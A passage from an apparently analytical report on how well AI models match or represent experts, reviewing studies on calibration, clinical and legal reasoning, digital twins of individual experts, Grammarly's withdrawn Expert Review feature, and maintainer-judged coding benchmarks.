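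They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that, even though they gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four.

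A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too low. A model that gave 25% to every true hypothesis and 5% to every false one would rank them perfectly but score (0.75² + 0.05²) / 2, or 0.28. Igoe and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were too low. The test may be partly responsible, because the researchers chose equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, and a model has no basis for assuming an even split. Telling the models to start from even odds improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

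How the models revised their probabilities is better evidence, because Igoe and colleagues measured it separately from the starting probabilities. The models revised them by too much. For example, a result might move a model from 20% to 50%, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or fourfold. If hypotheses given a fourfold increase turn out to have only twice their earlier odds of being true, the model should have stopped at 1:2, or 33%.

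Igoe and colleagues work at Edison Scientific, which trained its own model on tens of thousands of similar cases and reports that this model beats the others. The answer key comes from experiments, and no biologists gave probabilities for comparison. The study therefore tests a model's confidence against experimental results rather than against the confidence of experts.

Medical schools have a test that uses experts' opinions, the script concordance test. Test-takers read about a patient, learn a new fact, and judge how much it changes the case for a diagnosis or treatment. Their score depends on how closely their answers agree with those of a reference panel (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). The panel's most popular answer usually earns one point, and the others earn a fraction in proportion to their support. If the panel split 60–30–10, the three answers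 would earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a benchmark of 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored highest of the four models tested, at 63.6%, comparable to medical students but below senior residents. In a later round with ten models, the best scored 67.8%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, which looks like the same overreaction Igoe and colleagues found in biology.

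The scoring gives partial credit for minority views, but it doesn't test whether a model knows how divided the panel was. A model could get 100% by always choosing the panel's most popular answer. Specialists don't do that, and in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), 47 radiation oncologists averaged about 77 on a test of this kind for their own speciality. A model with a perfect score would resemble no individual specialist, and it still might not be able to tell a patient that the panel had split.

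### One model in place of 164 teams

Researchers can also disagree when they analyse the same data. In an earlier project, 164 research teams tested six hypotheses about a European stock-index future, using the same 720 million trades. Their estimates differed because each team made many small choices, such as whether to remove extreme values and use daily or annual figures. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, seven such choices allow 1,440 combinations.

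In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same task to agents based on GPT-5.2. They compared the estimates that teams and agents reported, and also used a common procedure to recompute every estimate from the analyst's choices. The table shows the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) in percentage points a year.

| Hypothesis | AI, recomputed | Teams, recomputed | AI, reported | Teams, reported |
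|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 3.5 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 9.1 | 354 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realised bid-ask spread | 6.4 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 9.0 | about 60,000 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

The AI estimates are more tightly bunched than the teams' for all six hypotheses when recomputed, but for only three as reported, so the headline result depends on the recomputation. For market efficiency, nearly every agent fitted a type of statistical model that only 36% of the teams had used. The agents also left extreme values alone, while about a third of the teams trimmed or capped them.

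Some of the spread in the teams' results is due to error. Many teams calculated an average daily percentage change and scaled it up to a year. With 250 trading days, this turns an average fall of 2% a day into a fall of 500% a year, but a positive quantity can't fall by more than 100%. The agents mostly avoided this method, and Huang and colleagues call some of the agents' departures from human practice "benevolent".

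The rest of the spread shows how much a published finding depends on choices that competent people make differently. Hundreds of runs of GPT-5.2 are closer to one researcher repeating an analysis than to hundreds of researchers, so a journal that relied on them would see agreement that doesn't exist in the profession.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) measures the missing disagreement more directly. It used a model to simulate how optimistic each respondent was in a survey of company finance chiefs. Among first-time respondents, the simulated answers varied on average only 26% as much as the real ones. For a group on whom the model had more past data, the figure was 90%. Models may therefore report a wider range of opinion if they have more data about the people who hold those opinions.

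### Judges who don't follow the law

In these studies, a narrow range of answers was sometimes a fault and sometimes an improvement. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, describe a case where it is hard to tell which it was. They gave GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run with 61 US federal judges. In the experiment, a passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and the court has put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

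Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's designers took that state to be the one where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

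GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from the law as a mistake. A legal standard gives judges discretion, and legal realists argue that judges bend rules for moral or practical reasons, and that the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. On that view, a perfectly strict machine could endanger the rule of law. This defence is not very convincing for the experiment, because judges who bent the law for the sake of justice would be expected to favour the sympathetic party, and neither the judges nor GPT-5 did. The judges may have had other reasons, but a model that imitated them faithfully would be close to useless as a judge.

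### Is matching experts the right aim?

The best reason for models to report expert opinion faithfully is that it lets people choose for themselves. If specialists split 60–40 between two treatments, a patient who fears a relapse may reasonably choose differently from one who fears side effects. They can't make that choice if the model presents the majority view as settled.

Most people can't check a medical claim, so specialists' opinion is often the best evidence they have about whether to trust a chatbot. When a model's answer differs from professional opinion, a doctor or regulator can hold somebody to account only if they can see that it differs and find out why.

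Experts make mistakes, and a model that learns to match them will learn the mistakes too. Models now outperform experts at some of the tasks that experts are known for. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, on more than 300 difficult published cases, Google's medical model AMIE included the correct diagnosis among its possibilities more often than board-certified clinicians did, even though the clinicians had test results that AMIE lacked. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes another study in which a model outperformed physicians on a variety of reasoning tasks. In *EconCausal* (2025), three economists answered 23% of the questions correctly on one task, compared with 50% for closed models, though the economists' score is only seven correct answers out of 30. In mathematics, where software can check a proof, it matters little whether experts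 would have thought of it.

The medical evidence is mixed. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* covers a study of 21 models. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive information, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of alternatives. AMIE's result concerns whether the right diagnosis was on the list, which is easier to score than whether the list included everything a careful doctor would consider.

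Expert error is a good reason not to train a model to give the experts' answer when it has a better one, but it doesn't justify misreporting what experts think, since the model can give both views. Someone with a case in Wyoming may want to know both what the law requires and what a judge is likely to do, and the experiment with 61 judges suggests that these answers are very different.

The evidence that models exceed experts also comes mostly from questions with a known answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a proof. It is weak evidence of how well models handle the questions that divide experts, which usually have no known answer yet.

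None of the tests in this section is among the 15 that developers highlighted most often in 2025, though several came out too late to be. The closest of those 15 is Humanity's Last Exam, which asks models how confident they are, but its organisers excluded questions on which experts would disagree. A test of whether models can report how experts are divided wouldn't be especially expensive to build. The St. Gallen panel already votes every two years, and before it meets, a developer could ask a model to predict how the votes will split. The results couldn't yet be in any model's training data.

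## Can a model speak for a particular expert?

The patient in the invented clinic may be more interested in what Dr. Holt, the advocate of lifelong treatment, would tell her than in how specialists' opinions are split. A chatbot that speaks for Dr. Holt has to give the doctor's reasons as well as her position. Suppose Dr. Holt believes that every relapse does damage that no later treatment can undo. A model that recommends lifelong treatment because tapering is inconvenient misrepresents her reasoning, even though it reaches the same conclusion.

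The reasons matter most when the patient asks something new, such as whether to stay on the drug before an operation. The model then has to apply Dr. Holt's way of weighing relapses against side effects to a case she has never discussed. If she has never written about pregnancy, for example, the model's answer should state that and then explain what her views on relapse suggest, so the patient can tell Dr. Holt's opinion from the model's guess.

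The model does not need to sound like her, since a plain summary could be faithful to her views. A model could also imitate her brisk manner perfectly and still recommend the taper she opposes. That would be worse than an ordinary wrong answer, because the familiar voice would give the patient a reason to trust it.

### Picking out the real Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested an imitation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They further trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on his writing. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. For each question, participants saw all five answers and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

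| Participants | Number | How often they picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | About as often as the experts |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | Close to chance |

The researchers had expected the experts to get about 80% right. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. But each question included four machine answers, which together received 49% of the experts' choices, or about 12% each. Dennett's answer was therefore about four times as popular as a typical imitation.

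The experiment tested whether readers could recognise Dennett, but an answer that sounds like him can still misstate his views. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, a draft from the same project, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) report asking the model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. Dennett thought the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" was misleading, and none of the four answers made that point well. The researchers also warn that a model might seem to represent Dennett's views, even to experts, without doing so.

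The test also gave no credit for declining to answer, since Dennett answered all ten questions. The result is early, too. GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, whereas a current model could read several of Dennett's books before answering. It would probably be harder to tell from Dennett, but someone would still have to compare its positions and arguments with his.

### Sounding like someone and judging like them

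People who know someone well may rely mostly on style to recognise them in writing. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had groups of three acquaintances play a chat game in which one player imitated another and the third had to spot the impostor. The players discussed invented emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and those who were wrong still reported 72% confidence on average. In interviews, players mostly mentioned word choice, typos, and signs of a diligent or outgoing personality, and rarely mentioned values or preferences.

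The researchers then built a model that imitated the study's lead author, using ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues picked the model over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked him over the model in 13 of 20. Both results could be due to chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related test in which further training on a person's messages captured everyday chat style better, while looking up relevant messages worked better for opinions and preferences. A company that chose the method that sounded most like Dr. Holt might therefore choose the one that is worse at reproducing her advice.

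*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) separates conversation from judgement. Its researchers built a model of each participant, had pairs of models hold a conversation, and checked whether each model liked its partner as much as the real person had. The simulated conversations helped predict real liking. Training a model on the participant's speech did not improve the predictions, and in a second, exploratory round it made them worse.

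### How a twin can score well by being average

In this research, a digital twin is a model that has information about one person and is meant to answer as that person would. In one early study, twins based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Figures like this can mislead because most people give fairly ordinary answers to most questions.

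Suppose a survey asks specialists ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Dr. Holt is 5 points from the average specialist on nine of them, but 55 points away on the tenth, which is about lifelong treatment. A twin that always gives the average answer is 95% accurate on the nine questions and 45% accurate on the tenth, or 90% overall. It reaches 90% without any information about Dr. Holt, and it is least accurate on the question that brings patients to her.

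*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measures how much personal information adds. It reports 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves, and compares each person's answers with those of a twin. The correlation in the table shows how well the twins tracked differences between people on the same question, so matching the average answer does not raise it.

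| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers would have been 62.9% accurate. Giving the twins the 500 answers made them slightly better at telling people apart, but no more accurate, within the margin of error, than giving them demographic facts did.

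People are also inconsistent, and no twin can predict a change of mood. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined how much this matters, using a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. It measured how far each answer was from the average for that question. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable between the two surveys, and most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but likes cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers. Additional training on human answers made the model worse at recovering it, even though in one of the two datasets the model's answers became nearly as varied as real ones.

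These twins represent members of the public, but an expert who has published for thirty years leaves much better evidence about the questions that matter. Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the other questions. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, the study of company finance chiefs, the twins' answers did predict individual executives' answers, and the twins did best when they were given the executives' answers to earlier surveys. The researchers say they can't tell whether the twins reproduce an executive's way of thinking. A twin given twenty cases in which Dr. Holt recommended lifelong treatment should predict the twenty-first, but that wouldn't show that it could assess a new drug as she would.

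### Following a researcher to a new subject

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a person's method to a new case. Its benchmark covers 217 AI researchers. The model reads a researcher's papers on earlier topics, then has to work out how that researcher would approach a problem from their most recent topic. The reference answer is the introduction to the paper the researcher actually wrote. One criterion, "taboo avoidance", is that the model shouldn't propose an approach the researcher has previously criticised.

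A model judge scored GPT-5.1 on how well it kept to a particular researcher's usual way of framing problems. GPT-5.1 got 4.26 out of 5 when it had that researcher's papers, 4.16 with no papers, and 4.08 with someone else's. Most of the score therefore reflects what almost any AI researcher might write. Three senior PhD students also rated 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts in each of two conditions.

| Papers the model had read | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Simple imitation of earlier work | Failed attempt at the researcher's thinking | Success |
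|---|---|---|---|---|
| On earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| On the same recent topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

The model often just reused a technique from the earlier papers. The equivalent for Dr. Holt would be a model recommending her favourite drug for a different disease.

The students agreed with one another only moderately. They also rated only models, and a researcher's former student might fail often too, since people change their approach when they change subjects. Co-authors and reviewers help shape introductions, so introductions are an imperfect record of one person's thinking. Still, the low success rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large collection of someone's writing is enough to reproduce their judgement.

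*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, proposes a better test for practitioners. Evaluators would test the twin on cases the expert has already decided, without showing it those decisions, and compare its answers with the expert's. They would also test an ordinary assistant that knows the expert's preferences, to see whether the twin adds anything. For Dr. Holt, the cases could come from fifty of her past patients, including some she declined to advise.

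### Two experts and their simulated debates

The simplest way to imitate an expert is to give a model a persona, a description of the person it should act as. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tried this in a project where two experts label what tutors do in lessons, such as giving a hint or praising effort. The experts had labelled 825 messages separately, disagreeing on 336, and then agreed on a final label for every message.

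For each of these 336 messages, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o debate the label for up to ten rounds. Each copy started with one expert's original label. In one version, each copy also received a persona drawn from that expert's PhD thesis. The debates reached the experts' final label in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without. The difference, about 15 messages, could well be chance, but there is no sign that the personas helped.

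GPT-4o also labelled all 825 messages under each persona without seeing the experts' labels, and matched the experts' final consensus label 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. He and colleagues caution that this comparison measures agreement with the consensus rather than fidelity to either expert. The debates have the same limitation. When two experts disagree, at least one must change their label to reach a consensus, so a model that perfectly reproduced that expert's original label would get the consensus label wrong. The researchers have both experts' original labels, so they could test fidelity more directly by checking whether each persona's labels match its own expert's better than the other expert's.

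In a third comparison, four models labelled the messages as each expert and with no persona. In the table, 0 would be chance agreement.

| What stayed the same | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The model, with different personas or none | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| The persona, with different models | 0.48 to 0.64 |

The choice of model affected the labels more than the choice of expert did. A thesis may reveal little about how its author would label "Good, keep going", so richer material could make the choice of expert matter more. But if the pattern also holds for medical advice, replacing the model behind a simulated Dr. Holt could change the advice more than replacing Dr. Holt with another doctor would.

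### Onix's claim and its test

Onix, a company that builds AI systems to represent individual health experts, argues that developers neglect fidelity to a particular expert. Its *AI Has a Fidelity Problem Nobody Is Measuring* claims more in its title than in its text, which says only that no benchmark combines factual accuracy, persona and groundedness to test a model against a specific expert's proprietary material.

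The Dennett study and the benchmark of 217 researchers both test models against real experts, so the broad claim is wrong. *TwinVoice* (2025) uses a model to compare a generated reply with a real person's for opinion, reasoning and style, and *HugAgent* (2025) tests whether a model can predict what a particular person believes and how those beliefs change. The narrower claim may be true, because outside researchers rarely have access to an expert's unpublished notes.

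Onix compared its system with ten commercial models on questions about seven health experts, with ten to forty questions for each. A model judge scored 2,080 answers on three dimensions:

- Accuracy is whether the claims are factually correct and the expert would endorse them.
- Persona is whether the answer has the expert's voice, vocabulary and way of framing problems.
- Groundedness is whether the answer can be traced to the expert's published work, documented positions and stated method.

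Onix converted the scores into Elo ratings and reports that its system led on the combined measure for all seven experts, by 132 to 350 points. It says a 280-point lead means winning 90% of comparisons, but the usual Elo formula gives 83%. By that formula, its leads correspond to winning about 68% to 88% of comparisons.

Onix's system had each expert's documents, some of them unpublished, while its rivals had none. Onix also wrote the questions from those documents, looking for cases where a general model would give a plausible answer that differed from the expert's. A lead could therefore come from the system's design, the documents, or both. Onix argues that searching an expert's documents isn't enough on its own, but it reports no test in which a rival could search them, which would be the most useful comparison to add.

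The accuracy results also make it unclear what Onix measured. GPT-5.4 beat Onix's system on accuracy for three of the seven experts without seeing any documents. It may have learned those experts' views from their published work, or the judge may have rewarded medically correct answers whether or not the expert held them. Onix's definition of accuracy combines matching the expert's views with being medically correct, and these conflict when the expert is wrong. Persona was a much more consistent strength for Onix's system, but it partly measures style. On groundedness, the system led for only four experts, and its advantage was slim.

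The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the ten rivals. Onix reports that the judge was 94.7% accurate on 351 calibration cases, but doesn't report asking the seven experts to grade the answers. This is a strange omission, because Onix argues that only someone who knows an expert's work well can spot the errors. To its credit, Onix discloses that the comparison isn't like for like, that different questions could shift ratings by 50 to 100 points, and that the judge once marked a rival's correct answer as a hallucination because Onix's own documents had a gap. The results are a vendor's evidence that its product represents these experts better than a chatbot that hasn't read their files, but they don't show that its design is better.

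### Grammarly's borrowed names

Onix says it uses experts' material only with their consent. Grammarly, the writing assistant, took a different approach with Expert Review, launched in August 2025. Paying users could submit writing and get AI feedback "inspired by" well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that the feature also used the names of less famous academics, that some of the people named were dead, and that critics said it misrepresented people's views.

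Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, withdrew the feature on 11 March 2026. The same day, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York. According to FlowingData (2026), which quotes a report in Wired, the suit puts the damages for everyone affected at more than $5 million. Pixel Envy's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit* quotes Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, as saying that the feature drew on publicly available information from other companies' language models. He promised that a redesigned version would give experts "real control over how they want to be represented".

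ClaimDepot describes four legal claims, all based on using people's identities for commercial gain without permission, under laws that include California's right of publicity and New York's civil rights law. Because the claims are about names, even feedback that King himself would have been happy to sign could lead to the same claims.

Accuracy is a separate problem, and it is hard for this kind of product because users submitted their own drafts, which the named experts had generally never read, so nearly every comment was a guess about a new case. People accept such guesses from a teacher who tells a student what King would think of an adverb, because the student knows the teacher is guessing. But a user who sees King's name beside a comment may think it reflects something he has said about writing like theirs.

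An expert who consents to being imitated can supply unpublished material and correct mistakes, but the imitation may still be inaccurate. Dennett cooperated with Strasser and colleagues and gave them his work, yet their model gave contradictory answers about his views. They shared sample answers only with his permission and advised checking every answer against his original work. An expert's private files can also contain other people's words. In the archive behind the chat game's imitation, the author had sent only 39% of the messages, and a doctor's files may contain details about patients who never agreed to help train a chatbot.

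It is much easier for an expert to decide whether a company may use her name than to supervise what the company says under it. Dr. Holt could check a hundred sample answers before signing a contract, but she couldn't read every reply before a patient did. She might not learn that the model had recommended a taper until a patient relapsed.

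## Do high scores predict expert-level work in use?

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it can hide errors that matter to a patient acting on a single answer. A model that matches an expert's average may still answer differently when asked the same question again, or make rarer but much worse mistakes than the expert. The expert score may also be a poor standard if the people who set it were few, rushed or from the wrong field.

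Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have long been concerned with more than a system's average performance. Flight software, for example, has to respond the same way every time, even if a less consistent program would do equally well on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes four properties from such fields: consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety.

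### Two systems with the same accuracy

In an invented example, two systems each check 1,000 prescriptions and get 900 right. A minor error costs $20 of a pharmacist's time, and a severe one puts a patient in hospital at a cost of $20,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 900 |
| Minor errors | 100 | 95 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 5 |
| Total cost of errors | $2,000 | $101,900 |
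| Expected cost per prescription | $2 | About $102 |

Both systems are 90% accurate, but system B does about 50 times as much harm. A short test could easily miss this difference. If one prescription in 200 leads to a severe error, a test of 100 prescriptions has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing no severe errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern of mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic failures as common among AI agents.

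An accuracy of 90% also doesn't show how consistent a system is. One system might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first system gets all five right on 90% of tasks, and the second on only 59% (0.9⁵). The second does worse on this measure, but its mistakes are easier to catch. If they are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs gives the right answer at least 97% of the time. Rerunning the first system on a task it fails produces the same wrong answer.

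### What a sound human baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their fields and qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and their performance statistics. Developers should also point out any important difference between the test given to people and the one given to the model. If five biologists average 60% without web access and a model gets 70% with a search engine, the model's lead may be due to the search engine. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgements obtained by a stated method.

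Practice falls short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with it and found noticeable differences. Benchmarks that combine text and images leave out even more. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 reported the human score, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Without those details, readers can't tell whether people misread a chart because it was difficult or because they saw it briefly on a small screen.

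### Twenty attempts at one statistics problem

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same job 20 times to measure its consistency and the size of its errors. The job came from a contest at the 2016 American Causal Inference Conference. Each entrant wrote a single script to analyse 7,700 datasets and estimate how much a treatment had changed the outcome for the people who received it. This is hard without random assignment, because people who get a drug may have been sicker to begin with. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in every dataset.

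Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians, who worked from written instructions without seeing the datasets. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model. The entrants' code had never been public, so it is less likely to have been in the model's training data.

The main measure was the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √[(1/7700) Σ ((estimateᵢ − truthᵢ) / σᵢ)²]

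where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the outcome in dataset i. On this scale, statisticians usually call a treatment effect of 0.8 large.

| Scripts | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Failed to run |
| 8 | RMSE comparable to middle-ranking entries in the contest |
| 4 | Notably worse than the human entries |
| 5 | RMSE of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion |

The human entries used more varied methods, but the standard deviation of their RMSEs was only 0.029. None of the model's scripts matched the best human entry.

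The eight respectable scripts all used an existing software package for a method called causal forests. The other nine that ran used a weighting method written from scratch. Such methods give more weight to untreated people who resemble the treated ones. They divide by estimated probabilities that can be close to zero, so a small mistake can have an enormous effect. Some scripts weighted the sample incorrectly, and others did not account for the form of the data described in the instructions.

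A few datasets can dominate an RMSE, so the largest values don't show how many analyses went wrong. A script that was perfect on 7,699 datasets and wrong by 1,000 on the last would have an RMSE of about 11. The script with an RMSE of 3.07, the mildest-looking of the five, had an average error of −2.8, which is possible only if it badly underestimated the effect in most of the datasets. Its errors may also be more dangerous in practice, because a statistician might miss them but would immediately recognize an effect of several billion standard deviations as a mistake.

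Each script also had to give a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Nearly all the scripts gave ranges that missed it too often. One came close to 95%, but only because its ranges were tens of billions of standard deviations wide on average. The eight causal forest scripts gave wider ranges than most of the human entries and still missed the true effect more often.

This evidence comes from one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. Neither side had access to the data, but a statistician entering a contest would probably try a script on made-up data first. An agent instructed to do the same might have caught the crashes and the billion-fold errors. Perrett and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that improving the prompt takes expertise, so the credit would belong to the person who wrote it. That is fair if the prompt names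 the best statistical method, but telling an agent to test its script before submitting it takes little expertise.

Someone who asked the model for one script had a 40% chance of getting one of the eight respectable ones and a 25% chance of getting one of the five disastrous ones. Critics point to the eight as proof that the model was capable of the work, but an employer would not call a statistician with that record an expert, however good their best work was.

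An agent can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes 27 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with data on 7,802 patients treated for an eye disease. Of the 18 runs that required a statistical analysis, 17 finished, and their estimates of how long patients kept or lost their sight were almost identical and matched the published study. But when the agent wrote its own analysis plan, seven of nine runs left out the same 184 patients, so repeating the analysis would have made the wrong number look more trustworthy. In at least six of these seven runs, the cause was a boundary written as "greater than" where the study had used "greater than or equal to", or the reverse.

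Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory and two contained errors that mattered clinically. Because of a coding error, one reported that patients with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good sight for less time. The published study was also an imperfect standard, since its code had skipped some checks of its statistical assumptions. The agent mostly skipped them too, but when the researchers asked for one of the standard checks, it ran it in 17 of 18 runs.

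### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software allows a direct comparison between benchmark results and professional judgment. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a model's fix as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

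METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

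Before adjustment for the human baseline, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 35 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests. After the adjustment, which holds the models to the same standard as people, the gap was 24 points, nearly a third smaller.

Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't consider the gap a fundamental limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The tests still can't detect when a working fix is hard to maintain.

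Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of well-known projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote its grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the "blocker" criteria, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. The other criteria add points for qualities such as readability. The benchmark also runs the tests an agent wrote for its fix on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't be testing the fix.

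One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same message, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution received no credit, even though any ordinary test would accept it.

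Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more blockers, and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
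| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst models in the table grew from about 11 points on the older version to 28 on the new one, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. So models with almost equal scores on one test of professional quality can score very differently on a stricter one.

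These scores don't measure the share of solutions a maintainer would merge. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, and none can score more than 100%, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared the blockers at least 45.5% of the time. The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply to one another. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle problems in the merged version, so some of the merged human code might fail too.

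Agents have beaten professionals at programming tasks where a computer can measure the result. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave agents five hours without internet access to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

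This is strong evidence that the agents have technical skill at the level of published research. It is more limited evidence that they can do a researcher's job, because the original researchers had to find a problem worth solving, while the agents started from a working program with the missing part marked. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data.

### When patients ask the model

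In all these tests, a professional or a computer judged the model's output. In a chat about symptoms, the result also depends on what the patient tells the model and what she does with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested this with 1,298 people in the UK.

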